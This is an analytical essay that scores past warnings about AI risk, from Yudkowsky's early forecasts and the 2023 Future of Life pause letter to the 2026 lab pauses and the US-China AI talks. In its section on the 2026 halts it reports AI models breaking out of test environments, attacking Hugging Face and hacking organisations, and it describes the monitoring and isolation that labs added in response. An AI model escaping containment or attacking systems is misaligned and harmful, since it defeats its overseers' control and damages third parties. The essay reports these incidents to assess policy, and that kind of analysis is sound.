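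The dates became vaguer at about the same time. A blog post of April 2004, *The Singularity Institute*, quotes the Institute as expecting smarter-than-human intelligence "in the next few years or decades", which covers almost any outcome within a lifetime. In 2007 the magazine Reason described the Institute's chief goal as making sure that whatever superhuman AI eventually appeared would be friendly to humans, without giving a date. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015, went further. In a 2012 paper, he declined to tell detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps is improbable even if each step is likely. The 1999 timetable, which set out events hour by hour, is a good example of what he wanted to avoid.

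In 2014, MIRI argued for several decades of preparation, and its case no longer depended on the danger being close. That makes it a better argument than the Institute's original one, but also much harder to check against events.

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that people might never get a clear signal to start work on AI safety. He noted that people in a room filling with smoke often sit still if the others do, and argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He argued that no event would do the same for AGI, so anyone who waited until all respectable people agreed that it was close would wait too long.

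The essay gives no deadline, so it cannot be scored as a window claim. But it does predict that no event before AGI will persuade people in general that it is time to act, which could prove false. Policymakers were more willing to act in 2026, which Amodei attributed to what recent models had shown. This is some evidence against the prediction, though the public, while more worried, is still far from general agreement. Yudkowsky has declined to give years of his own and called the practice "cognitively harmful". That is understandable after the experience of 2008 and 2010, but it means nobody can check whether his sense of timing has improved.

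### Two alarms in April 2022

In April 2022 Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, published a LessWrong post about a new "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI. As Garfinkel summarises the view behind it, there is a virtually 100 per cent chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so the most people can hope for is to die with dignity. The Institute had begun 22 years earlier by saying that there were ten years left to save the world.

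This warning is much harder to score than the early ones because it has no date. If advanced AI arrives and people survive, that would count heavily against it, though someone who allows a tiny chance of survival could still claim that the unlikely outcome had happened. If the warning is correct, nobody will be left to record the result. Yudkowsky still acted as though something could be done, and in 2023 he publicly called for a shutdown of advanced AI development.

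A few days after his post, another LessWrong user published *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and funds much of the work on AI safety. A single week's research papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM, had alarmed the author. He thought there was a more than 30 per cent chance that AI systems would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in three to seven years. He wanted the movement's leaders to switch to campaigning among AI researchers for limits on computing power, and he offered to discuss what had to happen within weeks or months.

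Readers who shared much of his worry still disliked the proposal. One, who knew many of the movement's leaders, pointed out that the post contained no plan. He feared that the movement would use up its influence on a complicated effort with no real chance of working. Another expected a successful alarm to produce hasty bans and shift power from researchers to government agencies that the movement could not control. A third noted that announcements of progress tend to cluster before major AI conferences, which would make ordinary progress look like a sudden acceleration, though he could not find a deadline that explained this cluster.

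By 10 April the author had withdrawn the call and apologised for a post he called "rash and ill-conceived". He no longer thought an alarm would lead to the careful, coordinated effort that was needed, but he stood by his probability. He had originally assured readers that nobody would lose credibility by raising the alarm, because the effects of AI would be obvious within three years even without a catastrophe. In the retraction he told them to take the episode into account when judging his opinions in future.

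The withdrawn post has held up better on the danger than on the action it proposed. Its range runs from April 2025 to April 2029, so it is still open. The threat to computer security that Amodei described in June 2026 is arguably the kind of capability the author had in mind, and it appeared a little over four years after he wrote. The action he proposed was premature, because campaigners could still reach AI researchers a year later, when the letter asking for a pause drew far more attention than a forum post could have. His retraction does not prove that he was wrong about AI, because he retracted only what he wanted people to do about it.

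### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In June 2022 Garfinkel used the Institute's early history to argue that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about it for a long time. He worried that "Death with Dignity" had frightened people, especially newcomers, more than the arguments justified. He thought that exaggerated certainty of doom could lead to bad decisions about which risks to work on, leave people anxious and isolated, and make the field look irrational. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

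He counted the forecasts of nanotechnology and of AI as clear failures. He added some more arguable cases, such as a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson in which Yudkowsky was confident that a small team with little computing power could suddenly produce an AI that transformed the world. He thought these examples showed that Yudkowsky tended to hold dramatic views too confidently. The nanotechnology forecast seemed to him especially informative because, as in the present case, Yudkowsky had been unusually sure that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

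Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and said that a complete survey would surely make a better impression. He also acknowledged that he had not fully read some of the works he discussed, and estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that he would want to correct something.

The angriest replies were about how young Yudkowsky had been when he made the predictions. One commenter compared the critique to digging up someone's school essays, and noted that Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel had already acknowledged that using such old material might be unfair, but he thought it was still informative because Yudkowsky had by then thought a lot about the subject and twenty is not all that young. Others replied that the early predictions were still part of Yudkowsky's record even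 though he had disowned them.

They are right about the deadline. It counts as premature whoever set it, and it was more than a young man's private opinion, since an organisation grew out of it and raised money from the public. Yudkowsky's age at the time matters more for how far to trust him today, which depends mainly on what he learned. In 2021 he returned to the subject in a dialogue about a "teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had forecast AI for 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. He accepted that this person had been plainly wrong, but wrote in his defence that almost nobody at that time put probability distributions on forecasts.

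That defence doesn't fit *The Plan to Singularity*. Yudkowsky wrote there that people should express beliefs as "curves and probabilities", and he gave 95 and 65 per cent ranges for when nanotechnology would arrive. He stated his uncertainty, but the ranges were too narrow and too early. A new warning with a careful probability curve could have the same fault.

Other critics defended Yudkowsky as a thinker. One argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, while people who never make bold claims have no record to criticise. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that and then giving real weight to Yudkowsky's view, because few people have a coherent picture of the problem. Garfinkel answered that inventing important ideas and giving reliable probabilities are separate abilities, and that he was questioning only the second.

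Two commenters then tried to work out how much the probabilities matter. One took Yudkowsky's chance of doom from AI to be about 99.99 per cent. Work on preventing a catastrophic pandemic would then be useful in only one future out of ten thousand, because in all the others AI kills everyone anyway. If the chance of doom is below 50 per cent, the same work keeps more than half its value. The defender replied that nobody should accept the extreme figure in the first place. He took the case of a research organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right, and supposed that Yudkowsky was 90 per cent sure of them while other researchers were 10 per cent sure. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30 per cent of the weight produces

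0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

which is only about twice the 10 per cent that a reader would get by ignoring him.

This correction is sensible for a warning whose only fault is too much confidence, but it would not have helped a reader of *The Plan to Singularity*. A reader in 2000 who understood Yudkowsky to be 90 per cent sure that nanotechnology would kill everyone unless AI came first might have cut this to 45 per cent. If the reader also accepted that a superhuman AI would be benevolent, *a* would still have been far below *n*, and the advice would still have been to build such an AI as fast as possible.

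## The 2023 letter asking for a pause

Eleven months after the forum user withdrew his call, a much larger group issued a public warning. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 that works on threats to civilisation, wrote an open letter to all AI laboratories, dated 22 March 2023. When Kahn (2023) reported on it a week later, it had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The six months mentioned in the letter refer to the pause it asked for, not to a deadline.

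### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asked all laboratories to immediately stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

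The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked developers to work with policymakers on measures including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

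Within days the Future of Life Institute had to explain what this meant. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, said that the pause would affect only the few companies able to train such large models, and that products already on the market could stay there. The FAQs suggested measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it, so that a pause could cover every training run above some threshold. But they did not propose a threshold, and neither the FAQs nor the letter explained how outsiders could check that a laboratory had stopped.

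### Whether the letter set a deadline

OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute quoted this and answered, "That point is now." The letter set a minimum length of six months for the pause, but it gave no date after which a pause would become impossible or useless, and it contained no warning that such a date was near.

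Kahn's first-day report did not add a deadline either. It opened with the moratorium and its famous backers. Warnings that it might soon be too late came afterwards, from signatories and from the institute itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell hoped that it was "not too late", and Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wanted politicians to act "before it is too late". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, used the same words as Bronson in *The Pause Letter* (2024), on the letter's first anniversary. The historian Yuval Noah Harari came closest to setting a deadline, though not a precise one. He wrote in September 2023 that unless people acted now, they might lose control of the planet "within a few years".

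The letter is therefore a call to act, and it cannot be scored as a claim about when the window for action would close. Max Tegmark, the physicist who was the institute's president, later talked about dates. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that the latest prediction for AGI was 2026, and that company leaders and researchers he spoke to had moved from decades to "two years from now, one year from now". Two years later, in September 2025, there was still no agreement that anyone had built AGI. But these were other people's estimates, and Tegmark said he did not know when it would happen.

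### Yudkowsky's article and the extinction statement

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the institute was asking for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a Time magazine article dated 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he wanted a complete shutdown, and he wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. He reasoned that people can usually learn from a failed first attempt, but a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to try again. He wrote, "We are not on course to be prepared in any reasonable time window."

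The dispute is about how long a pause would delay the danger, and with it the last useful date to act. If every developer stops for six months, the danger is delayed by at most six months, and perhaps less if they keep buying chips and improving their methods during the pause. A full six-month delay would be enough for a law that takes three years to put in place and would otherwise have come four months too late, but not for one that would have come two years too late. The Future of Life Institute conceded that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Yudkowsky thought they would take so much longer that only an indefinite stop would allow enough time. He gave no date for the danger, so his warning cannot be scored either.

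Two months later, many more people in the industry signed a much shorter statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, presented a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that year to warn about AI; Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The sentence set no deadline and required no action. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble said the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

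Hinton signed the statement even though he had rejected the pause, and Altman signed it even though his company was the most obvious target of the pause letter. Signing the statement meant agreeing that the danger was grave, but it did not commit either of them to stopping.

### What followed

By 22 September 2023, six months after the date on the letter, nobody had paused. In *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, Hurst pointed to new models from Meta and Anthropic, Llama 2 and Claude 2. The institute had asked laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, and neither model was generally thought to be, which weakens them as evidence that the request was ignored. But the institute had also asked for a public commitment from every major developer, and no such commitment was made.

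The list had grown from 27,565 signatures in early May to more than 30,000. The total is a better measure of public interest than of expert opinion. In the first days some people maliciously added other people's names, and the institute vouched only for the prominent signatories at the top of the list.

Politicians did respond to the letter. Hurst reports that it came up in a US Senate hearing and drew a formal reply from the European Parliament, and that Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, had not expected such a response. Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent signatory, complained in the institute's retrospective of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and noted that no new laws had passed.

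In March 2024, Aguirre listed further developments: President Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results with the government; the declaration that 28 countries had signed at Bletchley Park in England; and the European Parliament's approval of the EU's AI Act. He wrote that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act when the models under discussion were still of the GPT-3 generation. ChatGPT had already made millions of people curious about AI and some of them nervous. The institute claimed only to have "added to momentum". It is safer to credit the letter with the Senate hearing and the Parliament's reply, because the people involved referred to it.

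The pause the letter asked for had still not happened by December 2026. Developers had trained several generations of models more powerful than GPT-4, and the key actors had never all stopped at the same time.

### What the letter was for

Some of the letter's backers say they never expected a pause. Musk told a Paris conference in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" and had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Tegmark told Albergotti in September that he had not expected an immediate pause either, and that his key goal had been to "legitimize" a worry that many people were hiding for fear of being called Luddites. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, another signatory, said he had wanted to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. By that standard the letter did very well,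 and The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reports that Tegmark considered it a success.

The best evidence of the institute's aims is what it wrote before anyone knew the outcome, because campaigners can redefine their goals after a request fails. In its answers of 31 March 2023, the institute wrote that its "central hope" was that the companies would pause and use the time to coordinate. It added that the letter could "help channel the political will" for slower measures. The institute already had a political aim at that point, but it came second. Tegmark later put a version of it first.

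His account has some outside support. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in March 2023 that the people behind the letter had probably meant it as "a conversation starter". Pichai had an interest in not taking it literally, since his company would have had to pause, but he said this long before there was a failure to explain away. Musk's remark also came before the six months were up.

Judging the letter only by whether it made the concern respectable changes its goal slightly, so it is fairer to judge the request for a pause and the attempt to start a debate separately. The letter didn't bring about a pause, but it did start a debate, with a good deal of help from ChatGPT. Its effect on political will is harder to judge, because politicians need much less will to hold a hearing than to pass a law.

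Musk's and Tegmark's admissions also limit what a reader can infer from the signatures. Asking for a pause without expecting to get one shows that a signer was worried, but it is poor evidence that he thought those particular six months were decisive.

### The case against a pause

Hinton objected that "the research will happen in China if it doesn’t happen here". Pichai called the pause a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain if all held back but each has a reason not to hold back alone. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, thought the pause was "not plausibly implementable" and that debating human extinction was an absurd use of the public's attention. Mollman also counts Bill Gates and the US senator Mike Rounds among the critics. Others objected that the letter fed the hype about AI and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing,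 such as discrimination. The institute answered these objections in its FAQ.

The Future of Life Institute replied to concerns about China by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Tegmark added that Beijing had been stricter with its technology companies than Washington had, and that the Communist Party had its own reasons to fear a superintelligence it did not control. But a pause too short for rivals to catch up may also be too short to achieve much else. The institute had asked for "at least" six months, and a longer pause would have strengthened Hinton's objection.

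The disagreement about collective action is over what the companies wanted. The institute believed that they wanted a pause but felt unable to stop while others continued. If so, a public promise by all of them might have been enough, since each would keep its word as long as the rest did. But if each company preferred to continue while its rivals paused, promises would have achieved little without inspections and penalties. The letter's fallback, a government moratorium, was meant for that case. A government would have needed to detect secret training runs, and Tegmark argued that this was possible because the largest computing centres use megawatts of power and are visible from space.

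The institute's precedent for a pause was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Their halt shows that researchers can stop work for safety's sake. The comparison with AI is weaker because the developers were companies already competing to sell their models.

### The halts of 2026

For three years, the critics appeared to be right that a pause was not feasible. Then in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI suspended some research uses of its most advanced models, and more halts followed.

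On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company cited the attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in its own safety rules. It used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and to extend its monitoring, which it estimated would need computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that being monitored. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

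Anthropic followed on 31 August, reporting in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

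OpenAI's second pause was wider and came on short notice. On 20 September, a model in training escaped from the offline copy of the web OpenAI had built for it. The Reuters report (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*) gives the date as 2 September, but OpenAI's own statement gives the 20th. The company stopped frontier training, and by 25 September it had extended the halt to other work in which its most capable models used tools. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said it would resume only with additional safeguards and might have to pause again. Training restarted on 1 October, according to an OpenAI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

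The pause did uncover security problems. OpenAI had left a few connections open to services for purposes such as logging, and when it set its own AI agents to attack the system, they found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since trained its frontier models without live internet access.

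The longest halt so far is Anthropic's. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted better security for the model and better evidence that it would behave as intended. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller experiments continue, and these will make up for some of the lost time.

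Amodei does not regard this as a step towards the pause the institute wanted in 2023. He wants to slow AI development, but in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that it can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to race by doing so.

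### Was 2023 the last chance?

The halts of 2026 are good evidence against any 2023 prediction that competition would soon make it impossible for a company to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work, announced the halts and accepted delays. Accidents were not the only reason they stopped. Anthropic's November delay followed no incident, and OpenAI's August pause was partly a response to what Astra might be able to do.

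However, none of these halts came close to meeting the institute's terms. Six weeks is less than a quarter of the six months it asked for. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and no outside body was responsible for checking that it had stopped. Rivals were free to continue, and PYMNTS's headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta pushed ahead.

A halt by one company also does much less to delay the danger than a joint pause of the same length. Suppose the leading company is *g* months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for *p* months while the rival keeps working. The next advance then arrives later by at most

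min(*p*, *g*)

because after *g* months the rival gets there anyway. If the lead is two months, a six-month halt delays the frontier by only two. A company that is not in the lead may not delay it at all. This is why Amodei can reasonably call six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose US competitors are rarely more than a few months away, while someone worried about the whole industry finds it small.

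If all the American companies stopped together, *g* would be their lead over the best developer outside the agreement. Amodei says their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless China took part, a six-month pause could use up the whole lead, which makes Hinton's objection harder to dismiss now than the institute found it in 2023.

Some changes since 2023 may have made a general pause harder, while others have made it easier. More money is now at stake, with Anthropic raising $81 billion when it joined the stock market in November 2026. But the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic now call for slower development, which neither company was doing when the institute wrote to them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries". Even so, many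 of the employees who signed a public letter on the subject in July wanted only the option of a pause later, according to a policy expert quoted in Fortune (2026) who had spoken to them.

Showing that 2023 was the last chance for a pause would require showing that a pause was possible then. Critics said it was not, and neither Musk nor Tegmark expected the companies to agree. If a general pause was out of reach then and still is, no chance was lost in between. A claim that 2023 was the last chance would have been premature for halts by single companies. For a pause by everyone, nobody has yet produced the evidence to confirm or refute such a claim.

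We may learn a little more from Anthropic's delay, which Amodei has said he will extend if he is not satisfied with the progress on security by January. OpenAI answered his essay within hours. According to UA.News, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a flexible limit on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They did not offer to stop training while Anthropic waited.

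## The AI summits since 2023

Governments did not impose the pause, but they began holding international meetings about AI. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Further summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Several leaders warned during these years that little time remained to govern AI. Their warnings were mostly vaguer than calling a summit a "last chance", and a search found no speaker who described Bletchley that way.

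### What the leaders said

Seven weeks before Bletchley, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated. "So we have a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly", she said, according to the Commission's text, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023). She wanted the EU to adopt its AI Act as soon as possible, and she wanted a global scientific body for AI modelled on the IPCC, the panel that reviews climate research for governments. She did not say when the window would close or what people would be unable to do afterwards.

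The UK government, which hosted the Bletchley summit, came closer to setting a deadline. It expected considerably more powerful models to appear in 2024, and its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported that participants had "identified a narrow window for clear, decisive, and committed action". Presumably the window would close when those models came out. The action was only "to engage constructively, globally, and inclusively", and a government could claim to have done that by sending a minister to the next summit.

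One Bletchley session, on what AI companies should do, was more specific. It was chaired by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary. The chairs' notes, published as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), call for better company safety policies and add that this work "must be put in place in months, not years". This set a target date, but nobody claimed that a company that missed it could not write a safety policy later.

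António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, issued warnings about AI for more than two years. In July 2023 he told the Security Council, at its first debate on AI, that innovation would never again move as slowly as it was moving then (Guterres, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He repeated the point at Bletchley and called the gap between AI and its governance "wide and growing" (Guterres, *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In December 2024 he warned the Council that delay could increase the risks to peace (Global Issues, *Humanity’s fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*, 2024). On 24 September 2025 he said, "The window is closing to shape AI – for peace, for justice, for humanity" (Mishra, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, 2025).

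Guterres feared that countries would lose the chance to agree on international rules. He set a target date for only one of them, a binding treaty against weapons that kill without human control, which he wanted countries to conclude by 2026. He asked for it in July 2023 and was still asking in September 2025. This too is a target date, and countries that miss it could still sign a treaty in 2027.

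In his 2025 speech Guterres cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as proof that countries can agree on rules for dangerous technologies. These examples fit poorly with the warning that time is about to run out. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, dates from 1968, 23 years after the first bombs fell. But Guterres had already explained in July 2023 why AI might be different. Powerful models were widely available, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could be moved around the world "leaving very little trace". If he is right, rules that come decades late will do less good for AI than they did for nuclear weapons.

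### Bletchley and Seoul

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the risks of frontier AI were best addressed through international cooperation (UNRIC, *Secretary-General*). The United States and China were among them. The next day Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, pointed out that some people had said there could never be an agreement with China (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). The declaration showed that an agreement was possible, though a country gives up very little by agreeing that a risk exists.

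A smaller group, which Sunak called "like-minded governments", agreed with the companies that government bodies would test the next models before release. Until then, only the developers had tested new models for safety. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. Sunak wanted the British institute to be ready for the models due in 2024, and it was ready for at least some of them. Late that year, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. They had no power to stop a release, however, because the arrangement was voluntary.

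Participants also discussed much stronger measures. Several thought voluntary promises would eventually need to become legally binding. Others suggested that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or should start testing while a model was still in training. They left these ideas for the summits in South Korea and France.

The Seoul summit's main result was a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*. Companies promised to publish policies explaining how they would identify and manage severe risks from their models. This came less than seven months after Donelan's session had asked for progress within months. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already published safety policies a few days before Bletchley, so Seoul extended work that was already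 under way, but it did not make the promises legally binding.

### Paris and New Delhi

Leaders met in Paris three weeks after a new American administration took office. The French called the meeting the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The final statement was about inclusive AI. EA Crux Project's table lists 58 countries as signatories, but not the United States or Britain.

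The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government said the text offered too little on global governance and national security. Britain's refusal therefore did not show that it had lost interest in the dangers. Still, the two governments that had founded the first safety institutes were now outside the summit's main agreement, and the stronger measures left over from Bletchley had not become international rules.

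Meanwhile, the heads of AI companies were predicting earlier and earlier dates for advanced AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* collects some of these forecasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI had reportedly told President Trump that AGI would arrive during his presidency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave even odds of "Einstein-level" ability by 2030. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks as early as 2026 and "almost certainly" by 2030. These are forecasts of when the technology will arrive, not of when it will be too late to act, but if they are right, governments have very little time.

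The planned focus of the New Delhi summit was AI's "impact", according to EA Crux Project. That suggests another broad agenda rather than a return to the extreme risks that were the priority at Bletchley. But a planned theme is weak evidence of what a meeting achieved. The clearest sign that governments were again worried about extreme risks came from talks between two governments.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

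The United States and China made one notable agreement between Bletchley and May 2026. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. By then Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Amodei's warning about computer security, had shown how useful such a model might be to hackers.

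In September the two governments agreed that the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

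Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a US-China warning channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

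Two days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the AI dialogue there, and that its aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish minimum guardrails. That claim needs confirmation, because The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*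 (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

The rivalry had not eased. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He also said that America leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This kind of cooperation may depend on the gap staying that small.

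### Scoring the warnings

Most of these statements fail at the same point, because the speakers did not give a date.

| Statement | What would become impossible | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | Guiding AI responsibly | None | Unscorable |
| Bletchley chair's summary, November 2023 | Joint action before the next models | Roughly the end of 2024 | Depends on the action |
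| Donelan's session, November 2023 | Nothing stated | Months, not years | A target, partly met |
| Guterres, September 2025 | Shaping AI through international rules | None | Unscorable |

Von der Leyen's warning can't be scored as a whole, but we know what happened to her two requests. The European Parliament approved the AI Act six months after her speech. The scientific body took longer. In September 2025, two years after she had proposed something similar, Guterres was still describing the creation of an independent scientific panel on AI as under way. Anyone who had taken her to mean that such a body had to exist within a year would have been wrong.

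The Bletchley summary is harder to judge. If the action it called for was government testing of models before release, a 2024 deadline was premature. The institutes did some of this testing in 2024 and were still doing it in 2025, on models more capable than those that had worried the participants. "Averted" does not fit, because there is no sign that governments would have lost the ability to test later models if they had missed those of 2024.

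If the action was a broad international agreement, the summary looks better. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and refused to sign a different text in February 2025, only weeks after the deadline. One refusal does not prove that no acceptable text existed. By September 2026 the United States was making agreements about AI risk with China, but not with the other countries that had gone to Bletchley. A fair verdict is that a broad agreement had become much harder by early 2025, but nobody has shown that it had become impossible.

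Another warning from Bletchley has held up better than the general talk of a closing window, and it doesn't depend on a particular date. According to the notes from a session chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, nobody can withdraw an open-access model once it is released, even if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities. The chance to test such a model in time therefore ends on the day of its release. This deadline applies to each model separately, so governments that fail to test one in time can still test the next.

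### Was an opening lost in Paris?

People who regret the outcome of the Paris summit can point to how much was under discussion at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired a session there on loss of control, and its notes mention greater restrictions on frontier AI and "potentially even a pause". China and the United States signed the same declaration. Sunak claimed that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). On this view, governments had a rare opportunity to agree on binding rules, but they delayed until the politics had changed.

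It is hard to show that binding rules were ever achievable. Participants at Bletchley wanted them only "in due course", and even the like-minded governments settled for voluntary testing. Ministers' willingness to discuss a pause when nobody is asking them to impose one is weak evidence that they would do so. Stronger evidence would show that a major government was ready to accept binding limits in 2023 or 2024, such as a draft treaty or an offer made in negotiations. The summit's published records contain no such evidence.

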